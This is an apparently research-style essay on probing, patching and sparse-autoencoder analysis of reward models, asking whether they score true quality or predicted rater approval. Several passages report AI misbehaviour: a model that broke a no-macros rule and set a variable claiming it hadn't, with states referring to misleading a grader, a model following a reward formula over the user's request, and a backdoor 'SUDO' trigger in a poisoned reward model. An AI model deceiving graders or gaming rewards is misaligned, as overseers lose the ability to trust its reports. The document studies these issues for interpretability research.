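In ordinary data, valid proofs also tend to be neat and convincing. A probe trained to detect validity could therefore score well by detecting neatness instead. A two-by-two design avoids this by including equal numbers of outputs that are correct and convincing, correct and unconvincing, incorrect and convincing, and incorrect and unconvincing.

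A researcher could take a valid proof, plant a division by zero in a copy, and write a neat and a clumsy version of each. She knows which proofs are invalid because she planted the errors. She needs raters' verdicts to learn which are convincing, since her own impression may differ from theirs. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar way to get labels for the vault, in which a person operates it, tries to fool the people watching, and then reports what really happened. A good enough simulator could pass this check too.

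Both halves of the design have counterparts in the vault problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* keeps appearance fixed and varies the truth. It compares two futures that look the same on camera, though the diamond is safe in only one. The human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Christiano and colleagues also describe the reverse, two nearly identical situations in which tampering occurs but is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator.

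Written proofs are less clear-cut, because a valid proof and an invalid one can't be the same text. Rewriting a proof may also change its length or vocabulary, so the researcher has to check that these differences don't predict which cell a proof came from.

The table below gives invented scores for the four proofs. Each score in the approval prediction column is also the probability the rater assigns to that proof being valid.

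| Proof | Quality scoring | Corrected quality | Approval prediction | Cue counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, polished | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Valid, clumsy | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Invalid, polished | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Invalid, clumsy | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The scores alone distinguish some of the mechanisms. Polish has no effect on quality scoring, and validity has no effect on cue counting, at least with these cues. Corrected quality and approval prediction both respond strongly to polish and weakly to validity, because the rater catches some of the errors. But these two give the same score in every row, and cue counting could match them if some cue tended to accompany the errors that raters catch.

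Internal measurements can distinguish these cases. The first step is to check whether a probe has learned validity or polish. The researcher trains it on valid polished proofs and invalid clumsy ones, then tests it on valid clumsy proofs and invalid polished ones. A probe that detects validity will stay accurate, while one that detects polish will get nearly all of them wrong.

The next step is activation patching. Suppose the researcher finds the part of the state that carries validity and copies it from the run on the valid polished proof into the run on the invalid polished one. Under quality scoring, the score should rise from 0 to 1. Under cue counting it should stay at 0.8, and under approval prediction it should stay at 0.7 if the prediction doesn't use the validity state.

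Under corrected quality, the result depends on whether the patch also changes the correction. If the correction adjusts to the new estimate of quality, the score rises only from 0.7 to 0.9. If the correction stays at +0.7, the score rises to 1.7, which is higher than any of the four proofs normally gets. A score that high would be good evidence that the network adds a separate correction to its estimate of quality.

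The distinction also affects how a developer could repair the reward model. If the model computes a quality score and then corrects it, deleting the correction could leave a usable quality score. If the model counts cues instead, it has no correction to delete, and the developer would have to train it to score something else.

### How much a finding should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much these findings should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between quality scoring and belief tracking, which here includes all three mechanisms that reproduce raters' beliefs. All the likelihoods below are invented.

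A probe reads correctness accurately from the reward model. The observer thought this had a probability of 0.95 under quality scoring and 0.85 under belief tracking, where pretraining alone would often be enough to produce it. The probability of quality scoring becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

The probe's success hardly changed the probability of quality scoring, because the observer expected it under either hypothesis. A failure would have been more informative. Its likelihood was 0.05 under quality scoring and 0.15 under prediction of rater belief, so it would have lowered the probability of quality scoring to 25%.

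The researcher then patches the validity state from a valid proof into the run on an invalid one that raters find equally convincing, and the score rises sharply. Given that the probe succeeded, the observer assigns this result a probability of 0.6 under quality scoring and 0.1 under belief tracking. The 0.6 is not higher because the patch may miss part of a representation spread over several directions. The odds were about 1.12 to 1 after the probe, and the new result multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, to about 6.7 to 1, or 87% for quality scoring. If the score had not risen sharply, the likelihoods would have been 0.4 and 0.9, and the probability of quality scoring would have fallen to about 33%.

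Running more probes can't make up for a missing intervention. If ten successful probes counted as independent evidence, they would raise the probability that the reward model tracks output quality to about 75%. But if pretraining left a representation of correctness in the network, all ten would succeed for that reason, and the last nine would add very little evidence.

The figure of 0.1 assumes a particular mix of mechanisms within belief tracking. Suppose the patch has a 0.4 chance of raising the score sharply under corrected quality, because it may leave the correction unchanged, and a 0.025 chance under the other two mechanisms. If corrected quality makes up 20% of belief tracking, the average is 0.1. If it makes up 60%, the average is 0.25, and the same patching result gives quality scoring a probability of only 73%. The scores for the four proofs would help here, because corrected quality,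 unlike quality scoring, reproduces the raters' preference for polish.

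## What probes can read out of a reward model

Researchers have trained probes on reward models for correctness, helpfulness and sycophancy, among other properties. Nobody seems to have published a probe for what a rater believes. The existing studies also make little use of outputs that raters misjudge. Without such outputs, a probe for quality and a probe for rater belief can detect the same thing.

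### Two probes and their labels

To train a correctness probe on proofs, a researcher needs several thousand proofs whose validity she knows, because either a mathematician checked them or she planted the errors herself. If h is a layer's state at the last token, she fits a direction u and a constant c for that layer so that sigmoid(u·h + c) is near 1 for valid proofs and near 0 for invalid ones. She keeps the reward model's weights fixed and tests the probe on proofs of theorems not used in training.

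The labels used to train a probe must not depend on the raters' opinions, which is easy to ensure with multiple-choice questions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for example, trains linear probes on a language model's states, using the answer key to label the correct option 1 and the others 0.

A rater-belief probe uses the same states with different labels. The researcher might show each proof to ten people from the pool that supplied the reward model's training comparisons, give them the usual ten minutes, and record how many accept it. If seven accept the polished invalid proof, its label is 0.7. Outsiders can rarely recruit from that pool, so they would have to use people who make similar mistakes.

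The belief probe is almost certain to succeed on the final state, because the reward head is a linear readout of that state, fitted to raters' choices. A probe can use the head's direction w to predict which of two answers raters will prefer about as well as the scores do, so it adds no information beyond the scores. Probes on earlier layers are more informative because they can show whether the network separates validity from expected approval before the head reduces everything to one number.

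The correctness probe and the belief probe both need testing on disagreement cases, where most raters judge a proof's validity wrongly. Suppose most raters judge 9,000 out of 10,000 proofs correctly. A probe that reads only the raters' verdicts would match the validity labels 90% of the time and look like a good correctness probe, but it would be wrong on all of the other 1,000 proofs. A probe that reads only validity would look like a good belief probe for the same reason. To show that the network represents both properties, the researcher needs two probes that each match their own labels on the disagreement cases. The training set should also include plenty of these cases, or both probes may settle on the same direction.

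Question difficulty is another confound. *No Answer Needed* (2025) shows that linear probes on a language model's activations before it starts answering can predict whether its answer will be correct. A correctness probe on a reward model could just learn which questions tend to get wrong answers. Including both a correct and an incorrect answer to every question in the probe's dataset prevents this.

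### MRMBench

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that probes reward models for six properties of an answer: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, a linear classifier reads the final state at the last token, which is also what the reward head reads. The classifier trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and is tested on about 1,000 more. An easy version has two labels, such as correct and incorrect, and a hard version adds a label in between.

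GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average among the models in the main results, with 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. The baseline LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 75.2% and 62.0%. No model did well on all six properties. The correctness results for four reward models and a baseline from each model's family follow.

| Model | Correctness, two labels | Correctness, three labels |
|---|---|---|
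| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| UltraRM-13B | 72.6% | 47.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat (baseline) | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 28.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (baseline) | 62.5% | 29.0% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 58.8% | 36.0% |

With two labels, the reward models beat their baselines by 3 to 16 points. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from preference training, because Huo and colleagues describe the baselines as trained on preference data but elsewhere contrast one of them with a reward model trained on such data at large scale.

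The two highest scores also look odd. RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-2B differ in size and family, yet both get exactly 74.5% for correctness and 90.9% for complexity. Both correctness scores are above the 33% that random guessing among three labels would give. The scores may match because both probes gave nearly every answer the same label. A score for always choosing the most common label would help to check this, but the accuracy table doesn't include one.

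A bigger problem for distinguishing quality from belief is that the correctness labels record annotators' opinions. For every property except harmlessness, Huo and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with ratings from 0 to 4. If an annotator missed an error, a convincing wrong answer is labeled "correct", and the probe is scored as right when it agrees. MRMBench's correctness probe is therefore partly a probe for human belief, though not necessarily the belief of the people whose comparisons trained the reward model.

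Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models from two language models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons. They used each reward model to train the same language model and measured how often its new answers beat its old ones. For every property, accuracy on the three-label probe correlated with this win rate at above 0.8. The ten reward models differed in how much data they had, so extra comparisons could have improved both probe accuracy and win rate. A win rate is also based on judgments of which answer is better, so a reward model that predicts rater belief well could produce a high one.

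Finally, they propose inference-time probing to identify which properties a score relies on. It groups the states of labelled answers into clusters and measures how far a new answer's state is from each cluster's centre. They take a short distance as evidence that the score relies on that cluster's property. But the distance counts every dimension of the state, while the head uses only one direction, w. An answer can therefore be close to the "correct" cluster because of parts of its state that don't affect the score.

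The distances were still useful in training. When Huo and colleagues discarded samples that were far from every cluster, the language model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number at random gave 54.3%. This suggests that the reward model's scores are less reliable for unusual answers, whatever those scores track.

### Reading people's choices from a frozen language model

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested how well a probe can predict people's choices from the internal states of a language model that was not trained as a reward model. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. Kirin averaged the model's internal states over the last 384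 tokens of each conversation, trained a linear probe on 32,000 pairs and tested it on 8,000 others.

The probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the longer reply gave 51.8%, so length alone does not explain the result.

An earlier version of the paper had reported much higher accuracy and concluded that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies, not as a property of each one. Kirin has withdrawn the evidence for this. The pair probe takes the difference between the states of replies a and b, with no constant term, and its score is

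u·(h_a − h_b) = u·h_a − u·h_b

The right-hand side scores each reply with the same rule, u·h, and subtracts one score from the other. A reward head compares two answers the same way, so the probe amounts to a reward head trained on a frozen network. It could not represent preferences that don't reduce to a separate score for each reply. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock would have to score higher than scissors, scissors higher than paper, and paper higher than rock, which is impossible.

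Kirin also trained a probe to label single replies as chosen or rejected, then used its scores to rank the pairs. The probe ranked 60.8% of pairs correctly, which is not reliably different from 61.5%. Small nonlinear networks can test for comparisons properly. One that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, and one that read both together reached 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points. This left open whether reading the replies together helps, under a rule Kirin had set before fitting the networks.

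The earlier figures came from mistakes that other probing studies could easily repeat:

- Each pair entered the data twice, once as h_a − h_b and once as its exact negative. A random split often put one copy in training and the other in the test, so the probe got the test copy right for free. This produced an accuracy of 84.5%.
- The single-reply probe had seen the partner of 74% of the test replies. Partners share a conversation but have opposite labels. The probe tended to repeat the partner's label, so its accuracy was only 21.75%.
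- A larger evaluator scored 95.2% in a test that always showed it the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran this test and swapped the order, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%.

A second version of the paper corrected for these but cut off the ends of long conversations, where the replies differ. This made about 8% of the test pairs identical, and Kirin had counted each as an error.

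The corrected figures show that preference is only weakly readable from this model. They can't show whether the model tracks output quality or predicted rater belief, because HH-RLHF records only which reply someone chose, and a test of either hypothesis would use the same labels.

### Truth and another agent's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did separate the truth from what someone believes, though in a language model rather than a reward model. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The (story, statement) pair might end with "The milk pitcher contains almond milk."

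Each statement has two labels: whether it is true and whether Noor would believe it. The labels match if Noor saw the swap and differ in the half of the stories where she didn't. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the model's attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. On some heads, a single probe predicted both labels.

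They then altered the states to see whether the model's answers would change. Adding a random direction or the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect. Adding the direction for false statements that the character believes did change the answers. Mistral's accuracy at saying what the character believed rose from 33% to 66% when she was mistaken, but fell from 95% to 85% when she was right. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%.

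The results for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat were less convincing. Accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on mistaken characters and fell from 73% to 63% on the others, but the share of cases where the model got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. The change may mostly have made the model more likely to answer that characters were mistaken, without making it better at identifying which ones were. In Mistral, the direction also worked on other kinds of questions. Accuracy at inferring a character's belief from their actions rose from 22% to 38% when the belief was mistaken, but fell from 91% to 73% when it was correct.

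A similar experiment on a reward model would replace Noor with a rater and the milk with the validity of a proof. This is harder because we can't tell from a proof alone whether a rater will notice the error, whereas the story includes whether Noor saw the swap.

The closest work on reward models concerns sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained linear probes on the states of two open reward models, UltraRM and Starling-RM, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward model's score:

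adjusted score = R − λS

Here R is the original score, S is the sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. To test this, they had a language model comment on 300 poems after the user said they liked or disliked each one. They generated up to 32 comments at a time and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with UltraRM's original score, but less with the adjusted score.

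The probe shows that information about sycophancy can be read from a reward model's internal states. But its labels describe how an answer relates to the user who wrote the prompt, not what the rater will think of it, and a rater may notice flattery and mark it down. The experiment also doesn't show that UltraRM's head uses the probe's direction, because the penalty changes the score from outside the model. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

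Later work has continued to study language models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for instance, trains sycophancy probes on separate layers and heads, then uses the probes' directions to alter the model's behaviour. No one appears to have probed a reward model using raters' verdicts on outputs known to mislead them.

### Memorised labels and prominent properties

The control for memorising mentioned earlier comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the label only by memorising which one went with each word.

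For proofs, a researcher could give each theorem a random label, then train a probe on some proofs of each theorem and test it on others. High accuracy would show that the probe recognises theorems. Linear probes can do this too. A linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers can fit any labels on almost any set of 4,097 examples. Kirin's figure of 21.75% came from a linear probe that recognised conversations.

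Researchers usually use simple probes, large datasets and tests on new theorems to make memorising much less useful. These measures don't rule out a surface cue such as neat notation, which carries over to new theorems, so researchers still need cases where output quality and predicted rater belief differ.

Researchers can also compare the reward model with the language model it came from by training a probe on the language model, applying it unchanged to the reward model, and then training a fresh probe on the reward model. If the unchanged probe still works, the representation probably dates from before preference training. If only the fresh probe works, preference training may have moved the information to another direction. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites Nabi's finding that after one form of reinforcement learning on language models, a fresh probe is still accurate but its direction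 has rotated.

Some probes avoid labels altogether. This would be valuable where people can't judge the outputs, since any labels they supplied might be wrong. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed such a probe in 2022. For each proof, the network reads one text that calls it valid and another that calls it invalid. The probe gives these the probabilities p and q of being true, and training minimises

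(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one towards zero, so that the probe can't output 0.5 for everything. Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other yes-or-no property of the proof. A probe could give p = 1 and q = 0 whenever raters would accept the proof, and p = 0 and q = 1 whenever they wouldn't. Both terms would then be zero, even for proofs that the raters misjudge.

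Farquhar and colleagues proved this general point in 2023 and showed that it matters in practice. In one experiment, they added a fictional character's opinion to each text, and the unsupervised probe tended to predict that opinion instead of the right answer. A reward model may be especially prone to this problem, because its training encourages it to represent expected approval prominently.

Defenders can reply that a linear probe can use only properties that the network represents in a suitable form, which rules out most of the alternatives. But if the network represents both validity and expected approval, the penalty can't determine which one the probe tracks. A few cases where the two differ could, but they would require labels again and would have to come from proofs that someone can check.

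### Decoders that describe states in words

A decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's internal states. Unlike a probe, it might reveal that a reward model represents a reader's impatience even if nobody thought to look for it. No one seems to have published work that applies such a decoder to a reward model.

Some decoders answer questions about a model's internal states. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave a language model instructions, such as to adopt a certain persona, and recorded its internal states. They then trained a copy of the model to answer questions about those states, using the instructions to determine the correct answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to a decoder that accepts one or more states from any layer, along with any question.

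*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use questions. One language model turns a state into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Both models first learn from summaries of text, then train together to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

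These descriptions sometimes mention graders. In one training task, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its states referred to misleading a grader, but its written output never mentioned this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler case with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the description of an internal state and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into states and added the difference between them to the model's own state. After this change, the model gave odd numbers more often.

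So a language model can represent what a grader will reward, and its output can depend on that representation. In both cases, though, the model studied was the one whose output would be graded. Nothing obvious prevents the same method from working on a reward model. Its reward head can't generate text, so a developer would probably initialize the decoder from the language model that the reward model was built from.

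The main worry is that a decoder might guess. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection, text inversion, in which the decoder may just reconstruct the text that the model was processing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a decoder started from the same base model shares that model's prior assumptions. If a decoder describes a proof as likely to convince a hurried reader, it may have recovered part of the proof and reached that conclusion itself.

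Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that decoders also produce false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than those about details, and those that recurred across several tokens were also more reliable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by briefly rewarding accurate ones at the end of training. They also found some evidence that the descriptions are useful. The language model Qwen3-8B was usually better at naming a book's historical period or a writer's native language from descriptions of its own states than from the text.

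Another of their tests is closer to the questions one would ask about a reward model. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a mark beside the correct option, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to work this out from the decoder's description alone. The judge's accuracy improved early in the decoder's training, but neither more training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions. Whether a reward model would have scored a proof lower if raters were likely to notice its error is the same kind of question.

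## Which features the reward is computed from

Because the reward head is linear, a sparse autoencoder can show how much each of its features raises or lowers the score. But the features are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what each one represents, and they can easily mistake a feature that tracks predicted rater belief for one that tracks quality.

### The score as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a state h into a long list of feature strengths f_1, f_2 and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d_i and adds a constant vector c, which gives an approximation ĥ of the original state:

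ĥ = c + sum over i of f_i × d_i

To train the autoencoder, a researcher runs the reward model over many texts, collects its states, and adjusts the encoder and decoder until the squared distance between each state h and its reconstruction ĥ is small. This alone would allow every feature to be active at once, so some researchers add a penalty on the total strength of the features, while others keep only the largest few strengths and set the rest to zero. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept the largest 64 of 16,384 strengths.

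Write e for h − ĥ, the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The reward head's equation then becomes

r = w·h + b = sum of f_i (w·d_i) + (w·c + b) + w·e

The bracketed constants are the same for every output, so they cancel when two outputs are compared. If w·e is small, r is roughly the sum of f_i (w·d_i) plus constants. Each feature's weight in the score, w·d_i, is fixed and can be positive or negative. A feature with a weight near zero has little effect on the score, even when it is highly active.

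Here is an invented example with three features and the two proofs from earlier, the polished invalid one and the clumsy valid one.

| Feature | Weight w·d_i | Strength, polished proof | Strength, clumsy proof | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps follow from one another | +0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Clean notation | +0.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Possible division by zero | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

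The contributions add up to 1.9 for the polished proof and 1.3 for the clumsy one, so the polished proof leads by 0.6. This network detects the bad division and lowers the score for it, but clean notation raises the score by more. If the real scores differ by 0.9, the remaining 0.3 comes from w·e, so a third of the preference depends on something for which the dictionary has no feature.

The formula holds only if the dictionary describes the final state, which the head reads. If the dictionary describes an earlier layer, later layers transform its features in ways that no fixed weight captures, so a researcher has to remove a feature and rerun the model to see how the score changes, or estimate that change from gradients. Most of the dictionaries discussed below come from earlier layers.

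### Telling a quality feature from a rater feature

A quality feature for errors in proofs would be active whenever a step fails, whether or not a reader would notice, and would have a negative weight. A rater feature might be active on glaring errors but not on subtle ones. Another rater feature might represent "a hurried reader will accept this" and have a positive weight.

On ordinary proofs, a feature for validity and a feature for expected approval would be active in much the same places. The usual labeling method would therefore struggle to distinguish them. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. For a feature that raises the score of good proofs, those texts will mostly be both valid and convincing, so "sound reasoning" would describe them fairly whichever of the two the feature represents.

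The two-by-two set of proofs from earlier is a better guide to what a feature tracks than the feature's label. A validity feature should be active on the clumsy valid proof and inactive on the polished invalid one, and an approval feature should do the opposite. The label also doesn't show how much weight the feature has in the score.

### Surface cues in an older reward model

Two researchers applied this method to a reward model with about seven billion parameters, built from the language model GPT-J and trained on data from HH-RLHF, the collection of conversations that Kirin used. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six layers and searched for the features that mattered most on the 2,000 pairs with the widest gap in score. They used a gradient estimate to shortlist 300 features, then removed those one at a time and reran the model.

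Many of the selected features responded to stock phrases. One was active on "I don't know" and lowered the score. Removing this feature raised the score of one reply, which the human rater had preferred, from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text. Features for exchanges of thanks and for admissions such as "I stand corrected" raised the score.

The researchers then tested their interpretations of the features by writing their own replies. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong also raised the score, both on this question and on questions about the largest mammal and the number of planets. Removing the relevant features lowered the inflated scores, but usually not to their original level, so other parts of the computation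 must also have responded to the phrases.

This looks like cue counting. The model rewarded the phrases where they served no purpose, and the results can be explained without assuming that it represented a rater. It could still have predicted its raters fairly well if they tended to prefer polite and deferential replies.

One reader thought the features looked very superficial and asked whether the model was that crude or whether sparse autoencoders can only find simple features. The researchers blamed the model, which was old and separated chosen from rejected replies poorly, and guessed that a better one would not have the same faults. Another reader pointed out that the handwritten replies were unlike the training data, so the model might score ordinary replies more sensibly. The search may also have favoured crude features, since it used only the pairs with the most extreme gaps. The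 researchers saw many features that looked more relevant to helpfulness, such as staying on topic, but wrote little about them.

### Labels that name the topic

Shi and colleagues looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models of one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons and learned a dictionary three-quarters of the way through the layers. Writing a⁺ for a feature's total activity on chosen responses and a⁻ for its total on rejected ones, they gave each feature the score

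s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then read the texts that activated the features with the largest positive or negative s and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5.

To check these ratings, people rated 500 random features from the same texts. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's over 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. But this agreement shows only that both drew the same conclusion from the same examples. If two properties fit those examples equally well, people and GPT-4o will agree on a label that fits either.

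Feature 1472 has the highest s, at +0.59, which means it was much more active on the responses that raters chose as safer. Yet GPT-4o described it as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to discussion of harmful subjects, including replies that condemn them. If so, the label has the right topic but the wrong stance, and the stance determines whether a response is safe.

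Shi and colleagues tested their 32 features by altering the training data. They used the features to rank the training pairs, swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the pairs that most strongly favoured safety, and trained new reward models. Flipping 5% of the pairs this way cut the smaller model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on general chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. Flipping a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%. Deleting the 4% of pairs that the features ranked lowest raised safety accuracy to 94.2%, against 93.0% for random deletion.

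So the features pick out comparisons that teach a model about safety, and do so much more precisely than chance. But the experiment doesn't show that the original reward model computed its score from these features. Shi and colleagues chose features by how their activity differed between chosen and rejected responses, not by their weight in the score. Raters decided which responses were chosen, so a feature for "looks safe to a rater" would have passed all of these tests.

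In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to a feature for correctness. They used existing dictionaries for ordinary language models, without training a reward model first. One of their datasets was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They selected the features whose frequency differed most between right and wrong answers, measured how far each state lay along those features' directions, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

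According to Liu and colleagues, four of the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct. Their labels, from the public website Neuronpedia, are "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". Only "WRONG, untrue remarks" plainly concerns truth, and even that feature might be active when a text calls something false, whether or not it is false.

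The small network was also almost as accurate with random directions as with the selected features, identifying the better answer in 90.7% of TruthfulQA pairs compared with 93.6%. Information about correctness must therefore be spread widely through the state. This means that the success of a score built from labelled features is weak evidence that the score depends on the labelled properties.

TruthfulQA is still useful here because a model that predicted ordinary people's beliefs should often favour the wrong answer on it. Researchers could apply a dictionary to a reward model trained on ordinary raters' comparisons, then check whether a supposed truth feature stayed accurate on those questions and whether it raised the score. Liu and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA's own answers, so their training would not have taught the model the misconceptions that the benchmark tests.

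### Brittle features and contradictory scores

A reward model that tracked either quality or a stable estimate of rater belief should not change its mind over trivial rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how easily four open reward models do. The researchers began with pairs that each model ranked correctly and altered them in one of three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded both answers at the words that most affected the score, repeatedly, until the ranking flipped.
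- The researchers appended a warning that the better answer might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence praising the worse one as helpful and safe.
- They added the word "SUDO" to the prompt, for a model whose training data someone had deliberately poisoned to make it react to that word.

The appended sentences leave the original answer as correct as it was, so a flip is evidence against quality scoring. It is weaker evidence against belief tracking, since a rater who doesn't know the answer might take the warning seriously, though the researchers' definition assumes that people would keep their original ranking. Rewording with synonyms should have little effect on quality or belief, so those flips suggest a model that estimates both badly. But in the paper's example, the rewording also makes calm advice about drinking sound chattier, and a rater might care about that.

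In one example, about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model at first preferred the correct answer, August 2, 1776, to July 4, the date many people would give. This slightly favours the view that the reward tracks output quality rather than predicted rater belief, although the correct answer was also the only one written as a full sentence.

The researchers trained a dictionary for each model and gave a small classifier the differences in feature strength between the two answers. For Skywork's 8B model, on comparisons about harmlessness, this classifier distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, while the same kind of classifier reached only 50.9% on the raw states. The researchers attribute the flips to over-reliance on "unstable features", which predict preferences in ordinary data but change when the wording changes. The abstract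 of *Preference Instability in Reward Models* on the ICML conference website presents this explanation only as a hypothesis.

The classifier alone does not show which features the reward is computed from, since it might only recognise text that GPT-4o has rewritten. As a better test, the researchers found the features whose activity the alterations raised most, then set those features to zero or below while the model scored each answer. The table gives their results for two Skywork models on the harmlessness data, along with accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

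| Model and alteration | Flipped rankings restored | RewardBench 2 before | RewardBench 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, rewording | 29.5% | 87.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama 8B, appended sentences | 25.2% | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 4B, rewording | 44.0% | 83.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 4B, appended sentences | 60.5% | 83.0% | 57.9% |

Suppression worked best on the poisoned model, where it restored about 95% of the rankings that "SUDO" had flipped. It restored a smaller share of the other flips, so those depended partly on features that the method found but largely on something else. A second method, which learned a correction from all the features and added it to the score, restored 81% and 95% of the rankings flipped by appended sentences in the two Skywork models, with almost no loss on RewardBench 2. For rankings flipped by rewording, it restored only 21% and 33%. Since the researchers trained the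 correction to restore the right order, it works like an additional reward head and doesn't show what the original head used.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The drop on RewardBench 2 is nearly the same for both kinds of alteration, though the researchers suppressed different features for each. A likely reason is that the method also replaces the model's state with the autoencoder's approximation ĥ, which discards everything in e. If so, much of what the Qwen model uses to judge answers was in the part its dictionary could not reproduce. The researchers trained that dictionary on harmlessness conversations, whereas RewardBench 2 also covers mathematics and factual accuracy.

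A dictionary can reconstruct states accurately overall and still have this fault, because training treats errors in all directions alike while the score depends on only one direction. Suppose a final state has 4,096 dimensions and varies equally along each. The direction w then accounts for about 0.02% of the total variation, so an autoencoder that reproduced 99% of the variation could miss everything that determines the score. Real states vary less evenly, but overall reconstruction accuracy is still clearly the wrong measure. A more informative test would be to compute scores from ĥ and check how often they rank pairs in the same order as the original scores.

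The researchers who studied the GPT-J model suggested training autoencoders to preserve differences in reward as well as the states themselves. Of their six layers, the latest was the hardest for the autoencoders, which left a large part of its variation unexplained. The researchers suspected that late states in a reward model may not be sparse sums of features. That would be a problem because the final state is where features have exact weights in the score.

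### Reward models built to be readable

Developers can also build the readable parts into the reward model from the start. In ArmoRM's score, w_k is the linear head for the k-th named objective and g_k(x) is that objective's weight for the prompt x:

r = sum over k of g_k(x) × (w_k·h)

Developers of multi-objective reward models train each head on ratings for its own objective, such as helpfulness or verbosity. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that these ratings are expensive and that nobody can still see which features each objective's score is computed from.

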